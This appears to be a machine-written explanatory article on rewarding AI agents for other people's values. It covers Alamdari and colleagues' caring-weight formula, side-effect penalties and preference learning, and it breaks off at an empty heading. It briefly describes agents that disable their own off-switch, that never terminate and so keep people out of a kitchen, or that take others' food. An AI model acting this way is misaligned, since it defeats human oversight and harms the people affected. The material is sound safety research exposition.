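# How an AI agent's reward can weigh people's values differently without modelling each person separately

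## What it means to put other people into an agent's reward

Putting other people into an agent's reward means adding a term that rises and falls with how the agent leaves things for them. In reinforcement learning, the reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and the agent learns from experience to make the total as large as possible. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot chef in the shared kitchen of a student residence. The robot should clean up after cooking, leave some milk if others may need it, and keep the room safe for students with severe allergies. Suppose its reward covers only the meal. Shutting the fridge and wiping peanut dust off the counter take time and add nothing to the reward, so the robot learns to do neither, and the students who come in later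 find warm milk and an allergen that is dangerous to one of them.

### The kitchen as a Markov decision process

The standard model of this kind of sequential choice is the Markov decision process, which has five parts. The first two are a set of states, each a full description of the kitchen at one moment (fridge open or shut, onions raw or fried, what is on the counter), and a set of actions. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. A reward function gives the number the agent receives for each transition. The discount factor, written $\gamma$ and usually a little below 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. Some states are terminal, so the agent never leaves them and earns nothing more there. The robot reaches a terminal state when it goes back to its charger. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state,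 either the action to take or a probability for each action.

The return is the discounted sum of the rewards from some moment onwards:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, let serving the meal earn 10 points, and let every other action earn −1. A policy that fries, plates, serves and then stops gets rewards of −1, −1 and 10, for a return of −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2. A policy that goes on to shut the fridge and wipe the counter gets two more rewards of −1, which discounting reduces to −0.73 and −0.66, so its return is about 4.81. Under this reward, the policy that leaves the kitchen untidy is better, and more training would only make the robot follow it more reliably.

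Cooking does not always go to plan, so a policy may give different returns on different days. A value function averages over them: for each state it gives the return that someone can expect from there on,

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, G_t \mid s_t = s \,\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy. If one meal in ten burns and earns 0 instead of 10, the untidy policy returns 6.2 on nine days and −1.9 on the tenth, and the value of the starting state is 5.39.

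Value functions are useful here because they can be defined for people as well as for the robot. A student who enters the kitchen can expect more or less from it depending on its state, and a function from states to numbers can record how much. The robot's final state has a value of 0 for the robot, since no reward follows, but the student's rewards are all still to come. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, the preprint of the 2022 paper behind this approach, mostly assume that the agent finishes before other people act. They acknowledge that agents and people seldom take turns so neatly in the real world, though a household robot that works while the residents are out comes close.

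### Side effects, and why a penalty on change is too blunt

The open fridge is a side effect, a change to the surroundings that the task did not call for. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, illustrated the problem with a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box across a room. A reward that covers only one aspect of a large environment leaves the agent indifferent to the rest, so it may do a lot of damage for a very small gain on its task. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, narrow the term to effects that would remain even if the agent followed an optimal policy for its reward. Their definition covers faults in the reward and excludes mistakes the agent makes while training. The concern also applies to language-model agents. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the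 Model Spec*, a model with incomplete instructions should fill in the details itself while carefully controlling its side effects in the real world.

A designer can of course subtract points for an open fridge, and then for a dirty counter, a gas tap left on, the last of the milk. The list has no natural end. Several researchers have therefore tried a general penalty on change, which Lindner and colleagues write as

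$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda \cdot d(s_t, b_t).$$

Here $R_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward the designer wrote down, $b_t$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state lies from the baseline, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. A decent argument for the penalty is that people have already arranged their kitchens to suit themselves, so a random change is more likely to spoil something than to improve it. In its simplest form, the penalty also requires no knowledge of who these people are.

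The choice of baseline causes problems. If the baseline is the kitchen as the robot found it, the robot has an incentive to resist every change, including changes other people make, as Amodei and colleagues pointed out. In the kitchen, it would try to stop people from taking the butter. If the baseline is what would have happened had the robot done nothing from the start, the results of its task also count as deviations, so the robot can gain by undoing them after collecting its reward. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that earns its reward by lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls, then puts the vase back on the belt.

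Restarting the comparison at every step fixes that, but it also discourages useful repairs. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. Wind will knock over a vase indoors unless the agent shuts the door behind it. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so the agent avoids no penalty by shutting it.

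Even with a better baseline, the distance measure would have no term for whether anyone minds a change. Krakovna and colleagues note that making an omelette requires breaking eggs, and that a bonus for keeping the starting state reachable treats a broken egg and a kitchen fire alike, since neither is reversible. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant that is penalised for the mass of its waste. The penalty favours a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless waste. No choice of $\lambda$ fixes this, because a high value shuts the plant down and a low one risks releasing the toxic waste. The penalty would also discourage the plant from capturing carbon dioxide at no cost.

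Amodei and colleagues had already written that "if everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." In their view, an agent should avoid harming other people's interests, and avoiding change is only a proxy for that. For example, a robot needn't avoid washing a pan that someone else left dirty, because nobody will object to that change.

Krakovna and colleagues go part of the way towards this by rewarding the agent for the tasks it could still complete in the same environment afterwards. On its own, this bonus gives the agent a reason to take food away from a person who is eating it, because eaten food can't be used in later tasks. They remove that incentive by ignoring tasks that would have become impossible anyway. But the bonus still depends only on the agent's own abilities. A robot that can wipe up peanut dust at any time loses almost nothing by leaving it, even though an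 allergic student may then be unable to use the kitchen. Alamdari and colleagues start from this problem and use the value functions of others, whose abilities may differ from the agent's.

### Adding someone else's value

The simplest way to do so is to take the agent's own return and add a weight times another person's value for the state it leaves behind:

$$\text{total} = G_{\text{robot}} + w \cdot V_{\text{student}}(s_{\text{final}}).$$

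The number $w$ is a caring weight ("caring coefficient" in the papers). Suppose the next student has a peanut allergy, and the kitchen is worth 5 to her if it is clean and −15 if it is not. If we don't discount her value, the untidy policy totals 6.2 − 15$w$ and the tidy one 4.81 + 5$w$, so the tidy policy has the higher total when $w$ exceeds about 0.07. A small weight is therefore enough to make the robot clean up, provided that its reward includes her value at all. The formula also handles changes that people welcome, since these raise the total.

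Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, built a version of this that uses a weighted average instead of a sum. A "selfishness" parameter $\beta$ multiplies the agent's own value and $1-\beta$ multiplies the other's, so at $\beta = 1$ the agent learns as it ordinarily would. They compare their method of estimating the other's value to the golden rule. The program constructs an imaginary state in which the two have swapped places and estimates what that state would be worth to the learning agent.

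Both versions assume that the agent knows who the others are. Bussmann and colleagues' program locates one other agent, and they leave the case of several for later. But the robot in a student kitchen may not know whether two people or twelve will come in before midnight. Alamdari and colleagues avoid the assumption by using a probability distribution over value functions that need not belong to identified people.

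The formula also assumes that the agent knows what the others value. The agent can make a reasonable guess by imagining itself in their place when the harm could befall anything with a body, such as a fall or a collision. This fails with the peanuts because the robot has no allergies, so in the student's position it would expect no harm from the counter. Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge that many rewards are specific to one agent or one task, and that their method does not learn which ones carry over. The 2021 preprint mentions observation, simulation and crowdsourcing as possible sources for a realistic distribution of values, but it does not settle the question.

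The last presumption is easy to miss because the sum can be calculated without it, but adding 4.81 to 5$w$ makes sense only if the robot's points and the student's measure the same thing. If all of her numbers were multiplied by ten, her preferences among kitchens would stay the same, yet the weight at which the robot starts to tidy would drop from 0.07 to 0.007. The place-swapping method has a common unit because both numbers come from one function, but it has to assume that the other's rewards resemble the agent's. A penalty on change has the same problem because $\lambda$, as Lindner and colleagues observe, generally has to convert units as well as set a priority. Alamdari and colleagues suggest that caring weights might do the conversion, and add that finding the right ones may be hard.

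### Not knowing what one person wants, and people wanting different things

Suppose a robot can either keep the leftover rice in a pot or throw it away. Keeping it is worth 6 to someone who plans to eat it later and −2 to someone who needs the pot. Throwing it away is worth 0 to both. In one residence, a student lives alone, and given the robot's information, she is equally likely to be either kind of person. In another, there are two students, and the robot has reliable information that there is one of each kind. If the robot averages the values, it gets ½ · 6 + ½ · (−2) = 2 in both residences and keeps the rice.

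The sums agree, but the situations differ in ways that should matter to a designer. The first average reflects the robot's uncertainty about what one student wants, whereas the second trades one student's wishes off against another's. If the robot asks the student who lives alone before it acts, the expected value rises from 2 to 3, because it keeps the rice only when she wants it. Asking the two students doesn't help, because the robot already has their answers. One of them will get the worse outcome whatever the robot does, and more information about their wishes can't settle whether it is fair to favour the hungry one.

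In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) class missing information about people's preferences as a form of descriptive uncertainty, along with missing information about an action's context or outcome. They treat combining conflicting preferences as a separate task, and they consider the choice of procedure for it a moral decision, even if it looks technical. A distribution over value functions can make the two hard to tell apart, because its members may represent different people or different guesses about one person, and the average is calculated the same way in both cases.

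The same confusion can arise when training language models. In *Position*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that training a model to fit average human preferences treats differences between people as noise, as if everyone were reporting the same true answer with some error.

Pluralistic alignment is the aim that AI systems should be able to represent and serve people whose values and perspectives differ. For an agent that acts in the world, Alamdari and colleagues take this to mean pursuing its goals in a way that adds to the welfare of everyone affected and protects their ability to pursue their own goals. This does not necessarily require the agent to conform to their preferences or to social norms.

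### What the designer has to decide

Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, sorts the choices behind any such system into standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find them out) and aggregation (how to combine them). He argues that designers cannot leave these to the AI to work out, because any process that could work them out already has somebody's answers built into it. In the United States, women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. For an agent's reward his three headings divide further, roughly in this order:

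1. Whose values count at all. A robot that learns only from whoever switches it on gives standing to the cook and to nobody else, and next year's students have none unless the designer provides for them.
2. Whether the reward should track what these people want or what they are able to do.
3. Whether the agent needs to tell persons or groups apart, or can work with one pool of possible value functions.
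4. How it will find the values out, and from whose behaviour or answers.
5. What unit makes one person's numbers comparable with another's, and with the points for the meal.
6. How much weight the agent's own task gets against everybody else, and whether some people get more weight than others. The allergic student is the obvious candidate, but somebody has to say so and give a reason.
7. Which rule turns the weighted values into one number or one choice. A plain sum lets a small convenience for eleven students outweigh a serious harm to the twelfth if the convenience is large enough in total, and a rule that looks only at the worst-off student does not.

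## Representing other people's values without deciding how many people there are

So far the robot's reward has included one student, whose value function was known. Alamdari and colleagues replace that function with a list of possible value functions, give each a probability, and don't specify whose they are. The robot is then rewarded for the average value of its final state across the list, weighted by probability, so nobody has to count the students.

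### The reward formula

In their setting, only one agent learns. Everyone else follows a fixed policy and acts only after the agent has reached a terminal state. Alamdari and colleagues chose this setting because they doubt that an agent in the real world can make people cooperate with it consistently, or at all, whereas it can control the state in which it leaves things.

Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a finite set of value functions, each of which gives a number for every state. Let $P(V)$ be the probability of the function $V$, with all the probabilities adding up to 1. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in state $s'$, its reward is

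$$r_{\text{value}}(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is not terminal,} \\ \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V \in \mathcal{V}} P(V)\, V(s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is terminal.} \end{cases}$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward for the agent's own task, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The caring weight $\alpha_1$ multiplies the agent's own reward, and the caring weight $\alpha_2$ multiplies what it leaves for others. With $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$, the agent has its original reward. With $\alpha_1 = 0$, its own task adds nothing to the reward. The sum is an expected value, with each function's number for the final state weighted by that function's probability.

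The $\gamma$ in the second line places other people's future one step after the agent's last action. In reinforcement learning, the value of an action is normally the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the value of the next state. The second line has the same shape, except that the next state's value belongs to somebody else. If the agent stops after $T$ steps in state $s_T$, its return for the whole run is

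$$\alpha_1 \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_{1,t} \;+\; \gamma^{\,T} \alpha_2 \sum_{V \in \mathcal{V}} P(V)\,V(s_T),$$

where $r_{1,t}$ is its own reward at step $t$.

The next user may start from a different state than the one in which the agent stopped, so $V(s')$ can average over the states in which people are likely to find the kitchen, given how the robot left it. For example, if the robot leaves milk out at midnight, $V(s')$ can take into account that the milk will be sour by breakfast.

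Suppose the robot has served the meal and still has a large pan to deal with. It can leave the pan dirty on the hob and stop. It can also wash the pan and put it on the high shelf, which takes two extra steps at −1 each, or on the low shelf, which takes three. The robot has three value functions for whoever comes next, all negative because they count the steps that person will need.

| | Probability | Dirty, on the hob | Clean, high shelf | Clean, low shelf |
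|---|---|---|---|---|
| $V_1$: tall, wants the pan | 0.5 | −6 | −2 | −3 |
| $V_2$: short, wants the pan | 0.3 | −6 | −10 | −2 |
| $V_3$: wants the hob for tea | 0.2 | −8 | −1 | −1 |
| Expected value | | −6.4 | −4.2 | −2.3 |
| Robot's extra steps | | 0 | −2 | −3 |
| Total, with $\alpha_1 = \alpha_2 = \gamma = 1$ | | −6.4 | −6.2 | −5.3 |

The low shelf has the highest total, so a robot trained on this reward learns to put the pan there, although a tall cook would slightly prefer the high shelf. If $\alpha_2$ falls below about 0.73, the three extra steps lose more reward than they gain, and the robot leaves the pan on the hob.

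### Three readings of the same numbers

The calculation does not depend on whom $V_1$, $V_2$ and $V_3$ represent. Alamdari and colleagues allow each function to belong to a different person, all of them to be guesses about a single person, or anything in between. Any one function may also combine the values of several people.

The probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 could be the shares of visits that three students make, the robot's guesses about one student it has never met, or the chances that each of three floors uses the kitchen tonight, with each function an average over one floor's residents. As with the leftover rice, the average is the same under each reading, so the low shelf is always worth −2.3 and the robot chooses it.

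A designer can add a function to the list without deciding whether it stands for a new resident or a new guess about an existing one. The robot doesn't need a model of what actions these people can take or how the actions work, because the value functions already reflect this. In the 2021 preprint, Alamdari and colleagues also consider things that aren't agents in the usual sense, such as waterways and the climate.

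However, because the probabilities add up to 1, the sum is an average and doesn't grow with the number of people. If the list describes forty students instead of two, with the same mix of tastes, the low shelf is still worth −2.3 and the robot does no more for forty than it would for two. A designer who thinks the robot should do more for forty has to raise $\alpha_2$, and she still needs at least a rough head count to choose the new value.

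She also cannot single anyone out for a larger weight, because the distribution is unindexed, meaning that its functions are not tied to particular people. For the high shelf, the short cook's −10 has a probability of 0.3 and so contributes −3 to the average, whether the short cook is a real student who struggles with that shelf every evening or only an unlikely guess about a student who is probably tall. Alamdari and colleagues also consider replacing the average with the worst value on the list, but this would select the −10 in both cases. For designers who need to treat people differently, they provide a version with a separate distribution and caring weight for each person or group.

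### Rewards based on the agent's own abilities

The formula grew out of the future-task method, the bonus that Krakovna and colleagues gave an agent for tasks it could still complete. In their method, a future task consists of reaching some goal state $g_i$, which earns a reward of 1, while every other state earns 0. The value of task $i$ in state $s$ is

$$V_i^*(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right],$$

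where $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the agent itself would need to get from $s$ to the goal. A goal ten steps away is worth less than a goal two steps away, and an unreachable one is worth nothing. The bonus is

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s).$$

$F(i)$ is the probability of task $i$, and Krakovna and colleagues gave every possible goal state the same probability. The number $\beta$ sets the importance of future tasks, and they chose the highest value that still let the agent finish its current task. $D(s)$ is 1 in a terminal state. Elsewhere it is $1-\gamma$, because they treat the discount factor $\gamma$ as the probability that the current task continues at each step. Otherwise, the task ends and a future task begins.

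This bonus alone gives the agent a reason to take food from people, so the researchers added a comparison. An imaginary reference agent follows a default policy, such as doing nothing, and then attempts the same future task. The real agent earns the bonus for a task only once both have reached the goal. In a deterministic environment, where each action has one certain result, this amounts to using the smaller of the two agents' values.

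Krakovna and colleagues tested the comparison in a gridworld, a small map of squares on which an agent moves one square at a time. A conveyor belt carried sushi towards a customer. Without the comparison, the agent took the sushi off the belt in every episode. With it, the agent never did. When a small neural network estimated the values instead of an exact calculation, the agent interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode without the comparison and 0.05 times with it. In another gridworld, the agent had to push a box out of its way, and neither push allowed a return to the starting state. A bonus for keeping the starting state reachable therefore made no difference, and the agent pushed the box into a corner, where it stayed stuck. The future-task agent took a slightly longer route that left the box movable.

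Alamdari and colleagues show that without discounting, the simpler future-task reward, which has no reference agent, is a special case of their own. At $\gamma = 1$ its bonus vanishes in every non-terminal state, and the two formulas are identical if $\alpha_1 = 1$, $\alpha_2 = \beta$, $\mathcal{V}$ consists of the agent's own $V_i^*$, and the probabilities come from $F$. The match holds only at $\gamma = 1$, where $\gamma^{N}$ equals 1 however long the route is, so the reward reflects whether a future task is still possible but not how hard it has become.

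Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed, also concerns the agent's own abilities, but it penalises changes in them. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_i$, which can be random. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the return the agent could expect under $R_i$ if it took action $a$ now and then did as well as possible by $R_i$. The penalty for an action is

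$$\sum_i \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|,$$

where $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The designer rescales this sum, multiplies it by a number $\lambda$ and subtracts it from the task reward. Gains in ability count as much as losses do. An agent that disables its own off-switch keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that.

Turner and colleagues found that as few as five random auxiliary functions were enough to prevent side effects, although none of them described the damage to avoid. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli needed only one function in SafeLife, a much larger and more chaotic set of test environments. Researchers are still studying how to choose $\lambda$. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a way to adjust it while the agent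 is running, with a statistical guarantee on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run.

### Four experiments in a kitchen

Both methods can protect other people when their abilities resemble the agent's. Alamdari and colleagues designed four kitchen scenarios to test what happens when those abilities differ. In each, an agent prepares a meal, and then a second agent, the next user, tries to complete its own task. Every action carries a 1-point penalty, and both caring weights are 1.

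They compared three rewards. The first covers only the agent's own task. The second adds a value for the next user's task, calculated as if the agent had to do that task. The third adds the next user's actual value. The table gives the extra steps for the agent and then for the next user, compared with what each would have needed starting from the original kitchen and ignoring everyone else.

| Reward | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
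|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own task only | 0, impossible | 0, impossible | 0, impossible | 0, 0 |
| Plus the agent's own future value | 1, 0 | 1, impossible | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Plus the next user's value | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In the salad scenario, the agent takes its ingredients from the fridge. If its reward covers only the salad, it leaves the fridge open and the remaining food spoils. With either addition to the reward, it spends one step shutting the door. The two additions produce the same behaviour because both users have the same abilities.

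In the peanut scenario, cooking contaminates the kitchen. One step of cleaning makes the room usable for most people, but someone with an allergy needs it disinfected, which takes two. An agent that plans only for its own return stops after one step, and the allergic user still can't cook. The agent takes the second step only when its reward includes her value.

In the salt scenario, a tall agent that plans for its own return puts the salt on the top shelf, and the shorter person who comes next needs an extra step to get it down. Putting it on a lower shelf would take the agent no extra steps. In the cookies scenario, the next user wants to bake, and the agent, which has no use for the oven, turns it on before leaving. This takes the agent one extra step and saves the next user two.

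The middle row leaves out the future-task method's reference agent and counts steps, whereas Krakovna and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. Still, the last two rows differ only in whose abilities enter the value function, so comparing them is a fair test of that choice. The comparison is much less useful for deciding how large the caring weight should be. In the first three scenarios, a careless agent makes the next task impossible, which harms the next user so much that a tiny weight would probably have had the same effect. Only the cookies scenario has a real trade-off, and there the extra step is worthwhile for any $\alpha_2$ above 0.5.

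*Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, a workshop version of the work by Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, describes the set-up in more detail. The researchers used small, deterministic gridworlds with no discounting and repeated each experiment ten times. They trained the next users beforehand and took the value functions from that training. In all four scenarios, the agent was certain of the next user's value function. The set $\mathcal{V}$ therefore held one function with a probability of 1, and these experiments did not test spreading probability over functions not tied to particular people. A separate experiment, in which an agent decides where to leave a doll for several others, did use a short list of functions.

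The result for the cookies could have been different if the agent had been uncertain whether the next user wanted to bake. Let $p$ be the probability that they do. Heating the oven takes the agent one step and saves $2p$ steps on average, so with equal caring weights, heating it is worthwhile only if $p$ is more than one half, even if nobody minds a hot oven. Alamdari and colleagues warn that an agent with an inappropriate distribution might cause more side effects than before in a misguided effort to help.

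### Why the agent may never stop

The formula adds other people's values only when the agent stops, which can give the agent a reason to keep going. In the pan example, every expected value is negative because the next user has to take a few steps even in a well-kept kitchen. The robot can avoid receiving the −2.3 by never returning to its charger. Nobody else can then use the kitchen, because people act only after the robot has finished, but the formula doesn't penalize the robot for keeping them waiting.

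Suppose the pan is already on the low shelf, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\alpha_2$ is 5. Returning to the charger gives a reward of −1 plus 0.9 · 5 · (−2.3) = −10.35, for a total of −11.35. Staying in the kitchen forever gives −1 per step, for a discounted total of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − … = −10, so the robot does better by staying. With $\alpha_2 = 4$, returning would total −9.28, and the robot would leave. In this case, raising the weight on other people makes the robot keep them out of the kitchen permanently.

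Other formulas share this fault. Illanes, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent with only negative rewards and a discount factor below 1 may prefer taking a small penalty forever to taking a large one on the way to its goal. The same can happen without discounting if each run has a fixed maximum length. Attainable utility preservation has a similar problem. In the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, reaching the goal ends the run, so the agent can no longer earn any auxiliary reward. The penalty for this is $\lambda$ and the reward for the goal is 1, so an agent with $\lambda$ above 1 never finishes.

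Alamdari and colleagues prove that their agent will stop under certain conditions, with an argument modelled on a theorem by Illanes and colleagues. A terminating policy is one that eventually reaches a terminal state with probability 1, whatever state it starts from. Their Proposition 1 assumes that

- there is no discounting, so $\gamma = 1$;
- the agent's own reward $r_1$ is negative for every action before it stops;
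- at least one terminating policy exists.

Under these assumptions, every policy that is optimal for the reward with the expected-value sum terminates with probability 1. The proof is by contradiction.

1. Suppose that some optimal policy is not terminating. Then there is a state $s$ from which it carries on for ever with some probability $q$ greater than 0.
2. The model has finitely many states and actions, so there is a cheapest step, and it costs some fixed amount $d > 0$. A run that never ends costs at least $d + d + d + \dots$, and without discounting this sum grows beyond any limit.
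3. The runs that do end can't compensate, because each of them brings only negative rewards and one finite amount for the final state. Since the endless runs have probability $q$, the expected return from $s$ is $-\infty$.
4. Now take the terminating policy that exists by assumption. The new reward changes what the agent earns but not where its actions lead, so this policy still terminates. It takes a finite number of steps on average, each at a finite cost, and receives a finite amount at the end. Its expected return from $s$ is therefore finite.
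5. A finite return is better than $-\infty$, so the policy in step 1 was not optimal after all.

The argument doesn't depend on the size of $\alpha_2$, because other people's losses are finite however heavily the reward counts them, while the penalty for waiting for ever is infinite. But the proof does need $\alpha_1$ to be greater than 0, a condition the proposition doesn't state. If $\alpha_1 = 0$, the agent's own steps would carry no penalty, so it could wait for ever.

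The kitchen experiments meet the conditions, since every action there loses the agent 1 point and $\gamma$ is 1. The robot chef from the beginning does not, because its discount factor is 0.9 and it earns 10 points for serving the meal. The 10 points are the smaller problem. A bonus that the agent can collect only once adds a finite amount, so the argument still holds, whereas a bonus it could collect repeatedly would give it a reason to keep cooking. Discounting is harder to deal with, because it makes the total penalty for waiting forever finite, and the agent may then prefer to wait. A designer who wants to keep discounting has to check that stopping is still the better choice at the caring weight she plans to use.

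### When people act at the same time as the agent

Most kitchens do not empty out while the robot cooks. If it carries the only sharp knife around all evening, the harm to others happens long before it reaches a terminal state. In the preprint, Alamdari and colleagues give a formula for this case, which uses other people's rewards at each step in place of their values at the end:

$$r_{\text{sim}}(s,a,s') = \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \sum_i \alpha_i \sum_j P(r_{ij})\, r^{(i)}_j(s,a,s').$$

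For each other person $i$, $r^{(i)}_j$ is one possible reward function, $P(r_{ij})$ is the probability that it is the right one, and $\alpha_i$ is that person's caring weight. Each person still follows a fixed policy. If people changed their behaviour in response to the agent, the probability of the next state would depend on more than the present state and the agent's action, so the problem would no longer be a Markov decision process.

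This formula can also cover people who arrive later, provided the agent keeps receiving reward until everyone has finished. Otherwise, an agent could escape its share of other people's losses by leaving early, which is the opposite of the fault that Proposition 1 addresses.

Alamdari and colleagues tried the formula in a gridworld modelled on Minecraft. Two agents must each collect wood and a hammer, fetch the only key to a factory, make a box there and leave. If the learning agent takes the key with it when it leaves, the other waits in vain and loses 100 points. With $\alpha_1 = 1$ and a caring weight of 0 for the other agent, the learning agent takes the key and scores −24, while the other scores −123. Returning the key lowers its own score by one point and raises the other's by 90, to −33, so it returns the key once the caring weight exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011.

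Nothing more changes until the weight passes 1. The learning agent then lets the other agent use the key first, and finishes with −33 while the other finishes with −25. The total is −58 either way, so raising the weight above 1 only shifts eight points from the learning agent to the other.

Alamdari and colleagues had to remove some of the actions available in their other tests to keep this experiment manageable, because the number of states grows considerably when two agents move at once. The formula also gives each person their own index and distribution, so as written it requires knowing how many people there are, which the expected-value formula avoids.

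## Learning the distribution of values from people

The simulated users in the kitchen experiments came with value functions from their training, but real people do not. A designer can instead collect comparisons from people without recording who made them, let the robot use its own reward to judge other people's situations, or ask each user directly for a value function.

### What anonymous comparisons add up to

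Comparisons are easy to collect. A designer can show a student two photographs of the kitchen, ask which one she would rather walk into, and store the answer without her name. Chatbot developers collect similar data for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose between two responses, a reward model learns from their choices to score responses, and the developers train the chatbot to earn high scores. For the robot, the reward model would score kitchens instead of responses, and the score would serve as the value of a state.

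Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers $a$ to $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}}.$$

Training finds the scores $u$ that make the recorded answers most likely. The model predicts an even split between two options with equal scores, and predicts that 73% of answers will favour an option that leads by one point.

The model assumes that a single set of scores lies behind all the answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, examine what happens when it doesn't. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data. Who is choosing is the obvious case, but the day of the week, the instructions a person followed and a lapse of attention also qualify. They prove that with hidden context, and with every pair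 compared equally often, the learned scores rank the options by their Borda count,

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of options, $p(a,b)$ is the share of answers that prefer $a$ to $b$, and $p(a,a)$ is ½. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower.

The proof uses the fact that, with the best-fitting scores, the model predicts as many wins for each option as that option has in the data, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the option with more actual wins must get the higher score. The calculation does not include how much anyone gained from a win.

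The paper's main example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college. In one version, 80% of the users have high incomes. The paper gives no utilities, so suppose that other content is worth 0 to everyone, and that the grant information is worth −1 to a high-income student and 20 to a low-income one. On average the grant information is worth 0.8 · (−1) + 0.2 · 20 = 3.2, so the chatbot should show it. But only 20% of the answers favour it. Its Borda count is 0.35, compared with 0.65 for the other content, and its learned score is about 1.39 points lower, since ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.39. If the grant information were worth 2,000 to a low-income student instead of 20, the answers and the score would be the same.

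In this example, the majority opposed the better option, but preference learning can go wrong even when the majority is right about every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a numerical counterexample, which the table restates using three ways to leave a kitchen.

| | Worth | Average | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oven hot | 10 to 60% of people, 0 to the rest | 6 | 0.57 |
| Counter wiped | 3 to 90%, 1 to the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 |
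| As the robot found it | 2 to everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

Sixty per cent of people prefer the hot oven to either alternative, and it has by far the highest average. The wiped counter still gets the top score, because 90 per cent prefer it to the untouched kitchen.

The learned ranking does match the averages if hidden context acts like noise that is independent across options and has the same distribution for each. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition because the disagreement is concentrated on one option. In general, the Borda count depends on where an option falls in each person's ranking, so a very strong preference counts for little more than a moderate one. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't claim that the average is always preferable, and they warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

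### Learning a spread of scores

Their own proposal, distributional preference learning, gives each option a range of scores instead of a single one. In one version, the model learns a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each option, and predicts that people will prefer $a$ to $b$ with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A categorical version learns a probability for each of several fixed scores. In both, the spread stands for hidden context and not for a shortage of data, so it can remain wide however many answers the designer collects.

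The researchers tested this on a public dataset in which people compared chatbot responses, half the time for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They trained models on all the comparisons without labels showing which criterion applied. They then counted how often each model scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful response. The ordinary reward model did so for 25.1% of the prompts. The categorical model did so for 32.1% when they ranked responses by mean score, and for 13.4% when they used the 1st percentile of each score distribution instead. The categorical model's accuracy in judging helpfulness on harmless prompts was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

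The method also detected the mixture. The visible text explained 89% of the variation in scores for a model trained on helpfulness alone and 77% for one trained on harmlessness alone, but 53% for one trained on both. However, the researchers had first used GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite criterion, because in the original data a model could tell from the prompt which criterion applied.

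Ranking by the lowest 1% suits jailbreaks because the disputed response is the harmful one. In the Pell Grant example, the disputed content is the grant information, which low-income students need. If the model attributes the disagreement to that information, ranking by the lowest 1% will push it further down. Ranking by the mean also fails in the normal version, because with 20% of answers in favour, the grant information must get a lower mean than the other content, whatever the spread. The categorical version could represent a small group with a lot to gain, but these answers don't favour that explanation over others.

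A distribution for each kitchen also gives less information than a distribution over value functions. It can show that people disagree about the hot oven and about the high shelf, but not whether the same people dislike both. A designer can calculate an average without knowing this, but she needs to know it to find groups and give them different weights.

### Following the majority on each pair

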